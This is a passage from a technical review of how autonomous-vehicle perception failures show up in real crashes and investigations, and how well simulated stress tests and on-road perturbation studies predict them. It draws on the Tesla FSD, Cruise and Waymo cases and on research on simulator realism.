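Tesla's crashes happened in the conditions closest to those that researchers create in stress tests. They involved FSD, a driver-assistance system, so they are better evidence of what happens when the software and the supervising driver both fail than of how often perception fails.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car struck and killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in total, one of them fatal, and estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles have FSD and could be affected.

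FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. The alleged defect is in this software. Cameras, like eyes, work poorly in fog, but a supervising driver can compensate if the car gives a warning. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

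Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has not published the same detail for all of the original nine crashes, but its account of the additional crashes is the clearest official description of missed objects in any of the cases here.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA seven months after it happened, and started work on an update the next day, 28 June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has claimed that a newer technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare.

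The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Nobody has published how far FSD has driven in fog, glare or dust, so a crash rate cannot be calculated. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and the agency has not yet concluded that FSD has a defect.

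Stress tests, including the NIST simulations, had already shown that fog impairs detection. The match with failures on the road is unsurprising, but it shows that artificial weather can reproduce a kind of failure that occurs there. The usual tests are less helpful for the Tesla investigation because they measure how well a detector finds objects in fog, whereas NHTSA is mainly investigating whether the software detects that its camera images are degraded and how many seconds of warning the driver gets.

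### Incidents with incomplete explanations

Some serious incidents might have involved perception failures, but the published accounts don't establish whether they did. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped after hitting her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* identifies the collision detection subsystem as the faulty component. According to the company's description, quoted by NHTSA, the defect could make the car pull over after hitting someone low on the ground, when it should have stayed where it was.

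That description suggests that the software misjudged what had happened, which is close to a perception failure. It does not make clear whether the sensors had stopped detecting her, the software had misidentified the type of collision, or the software had followed a bad rule for what to do next. It does show that a car can cause harm after impact, when most collision tests have ended, so a tester who stops the simulation there cannot find this fault.

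Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, about Waymo's recent pace, would have such a collision once every two and a half weeks to six months. A failure can therefore be too rare for a small test fleet to encounter but still recur regularly in a large one.

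In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the summary NHTSA released when it opened an investigation, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. The summary includes no cause. The car may have detected the child as soon as was physically possible. If so, the remaining question is whether it should have been driving more slowly near a school with parked vehicles blocking the view.

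On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called the inability to handle such scenes a functional insufficiency and told developers to focus on fixing it.

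The letter doesn't name a company, say how many incidents occurred or give a technical cause. It refers to recognising and responding together, although the Waymo recalls show how different those problems can be. A car that drives past a flare needs better perception if it failed to detect the flare, but a better rule if it detected it. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) points out that the letter is a call to action with no defined performance standard, although a bill in Congress would create binding requirements.

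NHTSA also insisted that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", and they are certainly common in large cities. But burning vehicles and improvised roadblocks could still be corner cases in Schmidt and colleagues' sense if a model's training data contain too few of them. If so, the developer's data collection is at fault rather than the rarity of the scenes.

### Aggregate studies and adversarial inputs

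These cases cannot show how common each type of failure is, because they include only those that led to an investigation or a recall. Waymo appears often partly because it drives so much and files detailed reports. Larger collections of crash reports have less selection bias, but they contain much less information about the software.

*Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) uses such reports to classify what can contribute to a crash. The researchers drafted their scheme from 588 records in a public database, most of them from California, and tested it on another 117 California reports from January to September 2023. The scheme has 15 classes in three categories and includes mechanical faults, software threats and the driver's state of mind, as well as the car's surroundings.

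The scheme is more useful for designing tests than for measuring how often perception fails. The first set of records clustered around a few causes, so the researchers added cases from news headlines and personal experience to cover rarer ones. This made the list more complete, but the mix of cases no longer reflects how often each cause occurs. The 117 reports also include crashes in which another driver may have been at fault. The scheme puts failed cameras and lidars in the same class as airbags and seat belts. That makes sense for a list of vehicle parts, but it puts a broken camera in a different class from a working one that misses a pedestrian.

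The raw reports limit any study of this kind. An earlier analysis that Saffary and colleagues cite sorted crashes into five types, including sideswipes and collisions with oncoming traffic at intersections. Those types describe where the vehicles were, so a sideswipe could result from a missed object, a bad prediction or a human driver's mistake. Disengagement reports sometimes list perception as a cause, but their wording is too inconsistent for a reliable total across companies.

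Saffary and colleagues use "adversarial" for anything in or around the car that may contribute to a failure, including ordinary wear. None of the investigations and recalls described here attributes a crash to an adversarial example in the stricter sense of an optimised input. This is only limited evidence that such attacks do not happen, because the cases come from four companies and not from a search of all crash records. An investigator might also miss an altered sign, especially if the change were subtle or someone had removed it before the inspection.

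### Comparing the cases with tests

The table compares each case with the most similar type of stress test. A case counts as matched if tests produce a similar error under similar conditions, and as partly matched if only the error or only the conditions are similar. A match does not prove that a test would have prevented the crash, because most of the tests used research software or a different company's system.

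| Case | What failed | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian with a bicycle | Changing class, lost track history and wrong predicted path | Tests for class confusion and flickering detections | Partly matched |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Prediction based on a hidden section | Tests with partly hidden objects | Partly matched |
| Cruise, dragged pedestrian | Response after a collision | None | Absent |
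| Waymo, towed pickup | Predicted path | Adaptive stress testing, which also finds wrong predictions | Partly matched |
| Waymo, utility pole | Low damage score and incomplete map | None, since detection tests do not score expected damage | Absent |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Detection or response | Object-level corner cases | Partly matched |
| Waymo, school buses before the fix | Prediction combined with a rule about priority vehicles | No perception test | Absent |
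| Waymo, flooded road | Response to water that the car had detected | Road hazards edited into real scenes | Partly matched |
| Waymo, construction zones | Recognition of signs in Phoenix, and recognition or priorities in the Bay Area | Missed-sign tests and scene-level corner cases | Partly matched |
| Tesla FSD, glare, fog and dust (driver assistance) | Lost or undetected vehicles, and late warnings | Fog and glare perturbations | Matched for missed vehicles, absent for late warnings |
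| School buses after the fix, the Santa Monica child and emergency scenes | Not established | Depends on the cause | Unknown |

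## Whether test collisions resemble recorded collisions

Investigators and companies have explained only about ten crashes well enough to compare them with particular tests. A comparison of hundreds of crashes has to rely on details that nearly every report contains, such as the weather, the light and how the vehicles hit each other. These details can show whether tests produce the kinds of crash that happen on the road, but not whether perception failed.

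### Crashes in California and in a simulator

Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Real*, compared 282 crashes on California roads with 1,049 in a simulator. The road crashes come from reports that companies had filed with the state by June 2023. The researchers started with 603 reports and left out 67 older ones that were hard to read and 254 in which a person was driving.

The simulated crashes come from DeepScenario, a public collection of 33,530 short driving scenes. Its makers ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, on four San Francisco roads in the SVL simulator, and used search programs to look for scenes in which the car came close to a collision or drove jerkily. The car hit something in 1,050 scenes, and Song and colleagues discarded one as doubtful.

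The researchers could extract five attributes from both sources. The table shows three of them: weather, lighting and collision type.

| Attribute | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.53% | 50.81% |
| Rain | 4.97% | 49.19% |
| Daylight | 62.77% | 50.43% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.62% | 49.57% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.48% | 41.37% |
| Sideswipe | 17.38% | 34.60% |
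| Broadside | 8.51% | 10.39% |
| Head-on | 3.55% | 0.86% |
| Hit an object | 2.84% | 2.67% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 0.36% | 10.11% |

The other two attributes were the road surface and unusual road conditions, such as construction or potholes. The surface was wet about as often as it rained. About 3% of the California crashes and none of the simulated ones involved unusual conditions.

The shares of DeepScenario's crashes in each kind of weather and lighting mostly reflect its design. It uses clear weather and rain about equally often, and does the same with morning and evening. The crashes split almost evenly too, with 533 in clear weather and 516 in rain. This suggests that simulated rain and darkness had little effect on how often the car crashed, so these scenes may be poorly suited to studying perception. Song and colleagues raise the same concern about lighting, and DeepScenario's first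 author told them that the simulator's weather was noticeably unrealistic.

The California figure for rain is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had no data on how much the companies drove in each kind of weather. Only 14 of the 282 crashes happened in rain. It rained on 18.63% of days in San Francisco in 2023, so if crashes had been spread evenly over all days, about 53 would have happened on rainy ones. Driverless cars might cope well with rain, but the companies may also have tested less in it, and a rainy day usually has dry hours.

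The largest relative difference is in pedestrian crashes, with one in California and 106 in the simulator. A search program rewarded for getting close to obstacles is likely to use pedestrians, whereas a company testing on public roads tries hard to avoid them. The simulated pedestrians may also have behaved unrealistically.

### Similar crashes in different proportions

Two sets of crashes can contain the same kinds of crash in very different proportions, so Song and colleagues also measured how far each simulated crash was from the nearest real one. They turned every crash into a list of 32 zeros and ones, with a one for each value that applied, such as "raining" or "rear-end". They then compressed the lists to six dimensions, which kept 96% of the variation, and calculated the straight-line distances between them.

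After the researchers removed duplicates, 40 distinct crashes remained from California and 24 from DeepScenario. Of the simulated crashes, 17 had an identical match in the California data. The other seven were also close, at a distance of at most 1.07 from the nearest real crash, while some real crashes were as far as 1.40 from the nearest other real crash. When an algorithm sorted all the crashes into six groups, every group contained both simulated and real crashes. The researchers conclude that the simulated crashes are similar to real ones, even though the proportions differ.

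This result is weaker than it sounds because the descriptions are so coarse. DeepScenario has two kinds of weather, two of lighting and six of collision, which allow only 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 combinations, and all 24 occur. A program that picked all three at random would eventually produce the same 24 and get the same score. The match shows that the simulator can produce crashes in the same broad categories as real ones, but it is very little evidence about whether they happened in the same way.

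The unmatched crashes may be more useful. Six of the 24 combinations of weather, lighting and collision type do not appear in the California data, including a pedestrian hit in the rain. Such a crash could be an early warning of a kind that has not yet happened on the road or an artefact of the simulator, and the comparison can't be used to tell which.

The California reports also cover driving systems from several companies, including Waymo and Cruise, while every DeepScenario crash involves Apollo. Some of the differences between the two sets may therefore come from the software or the choice of roads rather than from the simulator. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and present the study as a proof of concept, because no two public datasets cover the same system on the same roads.

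The main problem for perception is that none of the five attributes records an error. If one driverless car runs into the back of a van it never detected, and a human driver runs into another driverless car waiting at a light, the two crashes can get the same 32 numbers and so a distance of zero.

California's reports include a written account and each vehicle's movements, which could distinguish some of these cases. The researchers had no equivalent for the simulated crashes, which they could not replay because SVL's maker had stopped supporting the simulator. They had to work out the type of each collision from the vehicles' positions, recorded every half second.

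### Correcting for an unrealistic mix of tests

A test set doesn't need the same mix of conditions as the road. Testers have good reason to include extra rain if they expect more failures in it, as long as they correct for this when they estimate how often the car will fail in ordinary driving. The correction is called importance sampling:

failure rate = average over all tests of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

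Here *x* is a scenario, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the car failed in it and 0 otherwise. The scenario has probability *p*(*x*) on the road and *q*(*x*) in the test set. If a scenario is three times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure in it counts as a third of a failure.

Suppose a car fails 2% of tests on dry roads and 10% on wet ones (both rates are invented). The table applies these rates to 10,000 tests with DeepScenario's share of rain, then corrects the result for a road where it rains 18.63% of the time.

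| | Dry | Wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5,081 | 4,919 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 102 | 492 | 594 |
| Weight, *p*/*q* | 1.60 | 0.38 | |
| Weighted failures | 163 | 186 | 349 |

The same tests give a failure rate of 5.9% before correction and 3.5% after it, so an unrealistic mix of tests does no harm if testers know the right weights.

Finding the right weights is harder. The 18.63% is the share of days with some rain, not the share of miles that cars drive in rain. If cars drove only one mile in 20 in the rain, the corrected rate would be 2.4%. The share of *crashes* in rain would also be the wrong weight, because it depends on how much cars drive in rain and how dangerous rain is. In the example, rain accounts for 19% of driving but 53% of failures. Song and colleagues recommend using the mix of conditions in real crashes to guide simulated tests. That is a sensible way to choose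 what to test, but the mix does not give *p*.

Reweighting also cannot correct for scenarios missing from the tests. DeepScenario contains no fog, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often Apollo would fail in fog, however they are weighted. A scenario that is too rare in the tests causes a milder version of this problem. If a scenario accounts for half of real driving but only one of 1,000 tests, that test has a weight of 500, and if it failed, the estimated failure rate would rise by 50 percentage points.

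*p* is least certain for the rarest scenes, which are often the ones testers care about most. Suppose a car always fails to detect a pedestrian who is carrying a large mirror. If one encounter in a million involves such a pedestrian, this flaw adds one failure per million encounters, but if one in 100,000 does, it adds ten. Nobody has collected enough data on people with mirrors to know which rate is closer to the truth.

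Small errors in a traffic model also multiply. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) gives the probability of a scenario as the probability of its starting state times the probability of each later action by other road users. If a model overestimates the probability of each of ten actions by 20%, its probability for the scenario is about six times too high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

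The paper's solution is to ignore how likely each scenario is and measure what share of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous for a given system. This lets testers compare two systems without traffic data. It does not estimate how often either would crash, because a scenario that happens every day counts the same as one that almost never happens.

### Estimating rare crashes faster

Importance sampling is most useful for crashes that are too rare to appear in ordinary simulation. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. That is one crash per million trips, so testers would need about ten million simulated trips to see ten crashes. If they put the cut-in in half of the trips instead, 2,000 trips would produce about ten crashes. Each crash would have a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate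 would still be 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in a million.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. The first simulates traffic that behaves like recorded traffic, but makes dangerous moves by other vehicles more frequent and uses weights to correct the crash rate for this. The second, like a driving exam, puts the car through set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, at several levels of risk. Neither test requires access to the car's software, so an outside body could run both.

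However, the method assumes that perception works. Liu, Wang and colleagues want to know whether a "functionally sufficient" car makes safe decisions, and in their main example the car detects an aggressive cut-in accurately. Such a test would underestimate the crash rate of a car that sometimes fails to detect the other vehicle. To include perception errors, testers would also need to know how often each error occurs, in what conditions and for how long. These are probably harder to estimate than the behaviour of other drivers, which researchers can record from the roadside.

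### Tests built from crash records

Testers can start with real crashes instead of searching for crashes and then checking whether they are realistic. *TRACE* (2026) uses NHTSA reports to reconstruct crashes in CARLA, a widely used open simulator. A language model infers the vehicles' paths from each report. The paper criticises earlier tools for using simplified roads that did not match the real location.

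In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used reports that companies filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. They began with 2,295 crashes involving automated driving systems and removed 384 whose written accounts were redacted. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. That left 235 crashes, about a tenth of the original number.

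The researchers described each crash by the type of road, what each vehicle was doing, and whether there was a work zone. They sorted the crashes into 20 groups and had a language model write one test for each group. The model first rewrote a crash account to suit the simulator, then chose starting positions and speeds. If the test did not cause a collision, the model adjusted it once to make it more dangerous. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the vehicles in 14 of 16 cases. Seventeen of the 20 tests matched their group in road type, vehicle movements and whether there was a work zone.

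Tests based on crash records did not always match the crashes. One group's records contained no useful description, so the language model invented a plausible one. The model could also replace a crash that was the other driver's fault, on the grounds that such a crash reveals little about the system under test. The selection also excluded stationary vehicles, which ruled out any crash in which someone ran into a stopped driverless car. These choices make sense for finding faults, but the 20 tests do not represent the crash record as a whole.

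Parashar and Fan's tests revealed some faults in simple rule-based driving software. It often hit traffic cones in work zones, and sometimes braked early and wavered when another vehicle was still far away. The collisions with cones resemble Waymo's problems in construction zones, but the causes may be quite different, because the tests did not involve camera images. Parashar and Fan leave tests of vision-based systems to future work.

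#### How crashes develop

A simulated crash can match a real one in type but develop unrealistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that in real crashes, drivers increasingly brake as the collision approaches. In scenarios from two earlier generators, the other vehicle usually kept accelerating into the collision. A car that fails such a test may therefore have failed against a vehicle that behaves in a way almost no real driver would.

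The CrashSim generator finds a similar real crash and uses it to guide the simulated vehicles. Emergency reactions such as braking took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes and 22% in CrashSim's, but 12% when its developers switched off the search for similar crashes. *RCG* (2025) also uses real crash data to guide simulated opponents, and reports that this led to fewer broadside and head-to-tail collisions.

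Peng and colleagues also compared CrashSim's mix of crash types with the mix in real crashes, using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, so it is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. CrashSim's distance from real crashes was 0.093, while the distance between the collision types from DeepScenario and California is 0.29. The two studies use different categories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a generator can get much closer to a real mix when its makers aim for one.

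The more realistic crashes also revealed larger performance differences between driving software. The best and worst of the five planners tested were 0.08 apart on a combined scale in ordinary traffic and 0.58 apart in CrashSim's scenarios.

But CrashSim copies crashes between human drivers, and driverless cars may crash differently, as Waymo's high share of front-to-rear crashes suggests. CrashSim makes tests of planning more realistic, but it doesn't test perception, because the planners received the positions of other vehicles directly.

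### Two generated scenarios on a closed road

Testers can also check a simulated failure by setting up the same situation for a real car. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with two of their generated scenarios. To make each scenario, a language model generates a dangerous road user based on traffic rules and common types of crash. An optimiser then adjusts the paths of nearby vehicles to block the car's view or escape route. In simulation, the generated scenarios caused collisions in 82% of runs on average, compared with 75% for the best earlier method.

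On a closed road, the researchers ran each of the two scenarios 15 times. In the first, a pedestrian stepped out from a hidden position, and the car reacted too late in 11 runs. In the second, the car turned left across the path of an accelerating scooter, and in nine runs it did not change course to avoid the scooter. The researchers had limited the car's speed for safety, which should have made both situations easier for the car.

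These results show that the scenarios can cause trouble for a real car as well as for simulated ones. The percentages are uncertain because 15 runs give 95% confidence intervals of about 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter. Liu, Guo and colleagues do not define how late a reaction had to be to count as a failure, and they do not name the car, citing commercial confidentiality. They also give no result for an attentive human driver. If the pedestrian appeared too close to the car for anyone to stop, we can learn little about the software from the late reactions.

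The experiment is also weak evidence about the simulator, because the main simulated runs used research software rather than the system in the real car. The track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* came closer to a matched comparison, since the researchers specified each scenario in simulation and then repeated it with a real vehicle. The closed-road experiment also does not show whether the car detected the pedestrian late or detected her promptly and responded slowly.

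Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of the scenarios and gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.8 out of 5. The rating is reassuring, but it can't replace *p* in the reweighting formula, because people can find a scene plausible even if it almost never happens.

### What simulators get wrong

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of simulator error. "False confidence" means a car passes in simulation but would fail in reality, and a "false alarm" means it fails only in simulation. False confidence can put a dangerous car on the road, and false alarms waste engineers' time.

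To measure both, testers have to run the same scenarios in simulation and on a track with the same driving system. Suppose they run 100 scenarios and get these results:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 12 | 8 |
| **Passes in simulation** | 5 | 75 |

The overall failure rates are similar, at 20% in simulation and 17% on the track, but eight of the 20 simulated failures are false alarms, and the simulator missed five of the 17 real ones. A comparison of totals, such as the one between California and DeepScenario, cannot show this kind of disagreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public benchmarks that report the full table.

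A review of 235 peer-reviewed studies of the gap between simulation and reality found that only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor or perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Three used all four, but even those did not necessarily trace how an error in a simulated sensor changed what the car did and whether it passed the test. Much of the work would be hard for outsiders to check because 80% of the studies reported no public code, data or other material. The review leaves out unpublished company work, which may be more thorough.

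#### Simulated sensors

Perception is one of the hardest things to simulate. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners said simulators have trouble reproducing materials, reflections, lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour. They thought the realism a simulator needs depends on what is being tested. A simulator with crude graphics may be good enough to test whether a car gives way correctly, because the planner needs only a list of objects, but it could be useless for testing whether the car detects a person in dark clothing.

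Researchers measure the realism of simulated sensors at several levels, and the simplest is the raw signal. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores simulated camera images by how closely they resemble real ones. For lidar, it uses the Chamfer distance, which is based on the distance from each simulated point to the nearest real point and from each real point to the nearest simulated one. An average over a whole scene can hide an important error in the simulation of a pedestrian, who may account for only a few dozen of many thousands of points.

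*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) counts the simulated laser points that fall on an individual object at each distance and compares the counts with those from a real sensor. The number of points is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so a person who returns 80 points at 20 metres should return about 20 at 40 metres. If the simulator produces 40 points at 40 metres, the detector may find the person too easily, and the test will make it seem more reliable than it is.

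A simulated signal can closely match a real one and still affect a detector differently. Prabhakar and colleagues' simulated cracks were statistically close to real ones but impaired pedestrian detection far more. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) therefore measures realism by comparing how perception models respond to paired real and synthetic images that show the same scene from the same camera position. It uses three fixed models, one that estimates a steering angle and two that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Since the viewpoint and the model stay the same, differences in a model's response should come mainly from how the simulator draws the scene.

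Simulated tests can also be compared with reality by how the car drives. *Cam2Sim* (2026) turns recordings of a real drive into a simulation in which the car can choose its own path. In a test on one urban scene, a camera-based end-to-end model's driving matched its real-world driving more closely in this simulation than in an ordinary one. The method is promising because it combines realistic images with closed-loop driving, but one scene is too few to show how well it works elsewhere.

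A small timing error can reverse a test's result, whereas better images may not change it. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph stops one metre short of a pedestrian in simulation. If the real car's computer takes a tenth of a second longer to react, the car travels another 1.3 metres and hits her. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to report narrow passes and failures separately from routine tests.

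#### Using an imperfect simulator

Song and colleagues recommend running tests in several simulators, partly because a crash that occurs in only one may be an artefact of that simulator. This check takes little effort and can also cover conditions that one simulator lacks, such as snow. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share a mistake. For example, they might all make wet roads too easy for a camera to read.

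A small number of real tests can correct the results of a much larger number of simulated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method called Sim2Val that does this using paired measurements. In the invented table of 100 scenarios, the simulated failure rate was three percentage points too high. If 10,000 more simulated scenarios of the same kind gave a rate of 22%, subtracting those three points would lower the estimate to 19%. The correction applies only to scenarios like those in the paired tests, so tests in dry daylight cannot correct a simulator's errors in fog.

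## Whether perception errors lead to driving failures

Even if simulated fog is perfectly realistic, a test that ends at the detector's output does not show what the car would have done next. If the detector misses a person, the tracker might fill in the missing detection, the planner might already have left enough room, or the car might hit the person. The most direct evidence comes from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who applied 72 perturbations to stored data and then tried as many of them as they could on a moving car.

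### From stored data to a real street

The researchers tested a camera system and a lidar system separately. The camera system was a small neural network that steered directly from images. They trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the test street. The lidar system removed the laser points on the ground, grouped the rest into clusters by distance, and treated each cluster as an object for a conventional planner to avoid.

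The stored-data test used 128 seconds of recorded driving, with each perturbation applied at several severities. The scores were the mean squared error in steering for the camera network and, for the lidar system, the share of its original detections that it still made.

The researchers next checked whether the car's computers could apply each perturbation within 33 milliseconds for an image or 200 for a lidar scan. Some detailed snow models took more than 20 seconds per scan. Five camera perturbations, including fog and rain, were also too slow, so the study has no on-road result for camera fog, one of the conditions in the Tesla investigation. A simplified lidar fog was fast enough, and the runs with it ended in collisions at all three severities.

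The road tests took place on a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars jutting into the lane. A run failed if the car swerved wildly at the start, turned too much or too little, left the road or hit something. Roughly two-fifths of the camera perturbations tried on the road caused a failure at some severity, compared with four-fifths of the lidar ones. The table shows some of the clearest disagreements between the road tests and the offline tests, whose figures are averages over all severities.

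| Perturbation | Effect on stored data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: simulated raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Completed at the highest severity |
| Camera: outlines drawn over objects | Steering error 0.65 | Completed at the highest severity |
| Camera: JPEG compression | Steering error 0.35 | Turned too sharply at the three highest severities |
| Camera: pixelation | Steering error 0.10 | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route |
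| Lidar: random loss of points | Kept 74% of detections | Completed at the highest severity |
| Lidar: missing beams | Kept 75% of detections | Collided at the two highest severities |
| Lidar: impulse noise | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three severities |

Pixelation had a small average effect on steering, but at one moment it changed the steering command by nearly half a turn of the wheel. Simulated raindrops caused an even larger momentary change, yet the car still completed its run. Where this happens on the street probably matters, since a car has more time to recover from a jerk of the wheel on a clear stretch than beside a parked car. Failures did cluster in certain places, including the curves in the middle of the route.

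### How well stored data predicted road failures

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the two kinds of test. It ignores the size of each effect and asks only whether two lists put things in the same order. With *n* items and no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an item's positions in the two lists. A ρ of 1 means the lists have the same order, 0 means their orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If five perturbations rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 offline and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the road, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8, even though the worst perturbation offline is only the second worst on the road.

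For the camera network, offline steering error had a correlation of 0.56 with failure rate on the road (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.64). For lidar, lost detections had a correlation of 0.40 with failure rate (0.16 to 0.61), while errors in the position of detected objects had a correlation of only 0.19, with an interval that included zero.

For the camera network, none of the five combinations of perturbation and severity with the largest offline error were among the five with the highest failure rate on the road (an overlap of 0). For lidar, two of the five matched (an overlap of 0.40).

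The overlaps probably make the match look worse than it is. The published results give one outcome for each combination, so many combinations tie for the worst failure rate, and the choice of five is partly arbitrary. Chance can also affect the result of a single run. The correlations are more informative. They suggest that offline results help testers decide what to try first on the road, but not what to leave out.

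### Retraining on altered images

The researchers then retrained the camera network on its original images plus one altered copy of each, and drove both versions down the full street in real conditions. With mud on the windscreen, sun glare or raindrops, the original network completed none of its nine runs, while the retrained one completed all nine. On wet ground, the original completed one run of three and the retrained network completed all three. The difference between nine completed runs and none is too large to be luck, although nine successes in nine runs are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 72%.

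The artificial perturbations did not have to look realistic to be useful for training, but they were less reliable as tests. The original network completed its run with simulated raindrops at the highest severity, but it failed every run with real ones, after 35% to 61% of the route. The real-weather runs covered a longer stretch of the street, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a developer who relied on the simulated raindrops would have missed these failures. Simulated glare was a better guide, because it caused failures at its three highest severities and real glare caused a collision in every run.

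The study covers one car on one street at 20 km/h, and the camera network had trained on that street, though in a different season. The camera and lidar systems are both research systems, and each relied on a single type of sensor. The lidar system finds objects by geometric clustering rather than learning, so its results may not apply to the neural networks that most developers use. An earlier simulation study of two camera-based systems, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025), found that all 32 of its image perturbations exposed failures. On the street, more than half of the camera perturbations caused none. This difference is a reason not to assume that failure counts from one setting apply in another, though it does not prove that simulation is harsher, because the two studies used different networks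 and roads.

### Why some errors reach the brakes

#### Timing and tracking

The same perception error can be harmless or fatal depending on when it happens. The car in the earlier stopping example needs 21.7 metres to stop from 30 mph. If it loses track of the pedestrian for one second and continues at the same speed, it travels another 13.4 metres, so she must be at least 35.1 metres away when the error begins for the car to stop in time. The table shows what happens if she is standing in the lane and the car has no record of her during that second.

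| Distance when the track is lost | Distance when it returns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 46.6 m | Stops with 24.9 m to spare |
| 40 m | 26.6 m | Stops with 4.9 m to spare |
| 30 m | 16.6 m | Hits her at about 17 mph |
| 21.7 m | 8.3 m | Hits her at about 28 mph |

A detection score would count all four gaps equally, although only two of them lead to a collision.

Trackers are partly meant to cover such gaps in detection. The tracker in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) keeps an object for one second after its last detection. With that tracker, the planner would not lose the pedestrian during a 0.8-second gap, and would lose the pedestrian for only half a second during a 1.5-second gap. The drawback is that the tracker also keeps falsely detected objects for an extra second.

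Many trackers also wait before they accept a new object. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) passed an object to the planner only after tracking it for four frames in a row. At 20 frames a second, this adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 metres. The wait filters out brief false detections, but it can make the effect of flickering detections much worse. If a detector repeatedly finds a pedestrian in three frames and misses her in the fourth, it detects her in 75% of frames, yet a tracker with a strict four-frame rule would never pass her to the planner.

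*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) describes a simulated crash in which perception errors led Baidu's Apollo 7.0 to hit a pedestrian. Over four seconds ending shortly before impact, Apollo detected her in about 45% of frames. It missed her for a few frames at close range and planned a new path without accounting for her. It began detecting her reliably about half a second before impact, and the car braked too late.

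#### Spare sensors and spare room

Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 five-second scenes, using search programs to make them difficult for perception. With camera and lidar combined, Apollo found a median of 60% of the obstacles in one set of 300 scenes. It detected cars in a median of 80% of frames and pedestrians in 30%. Yet the researchers report harmful outcomes in just 11 scenes, mostly collisions.

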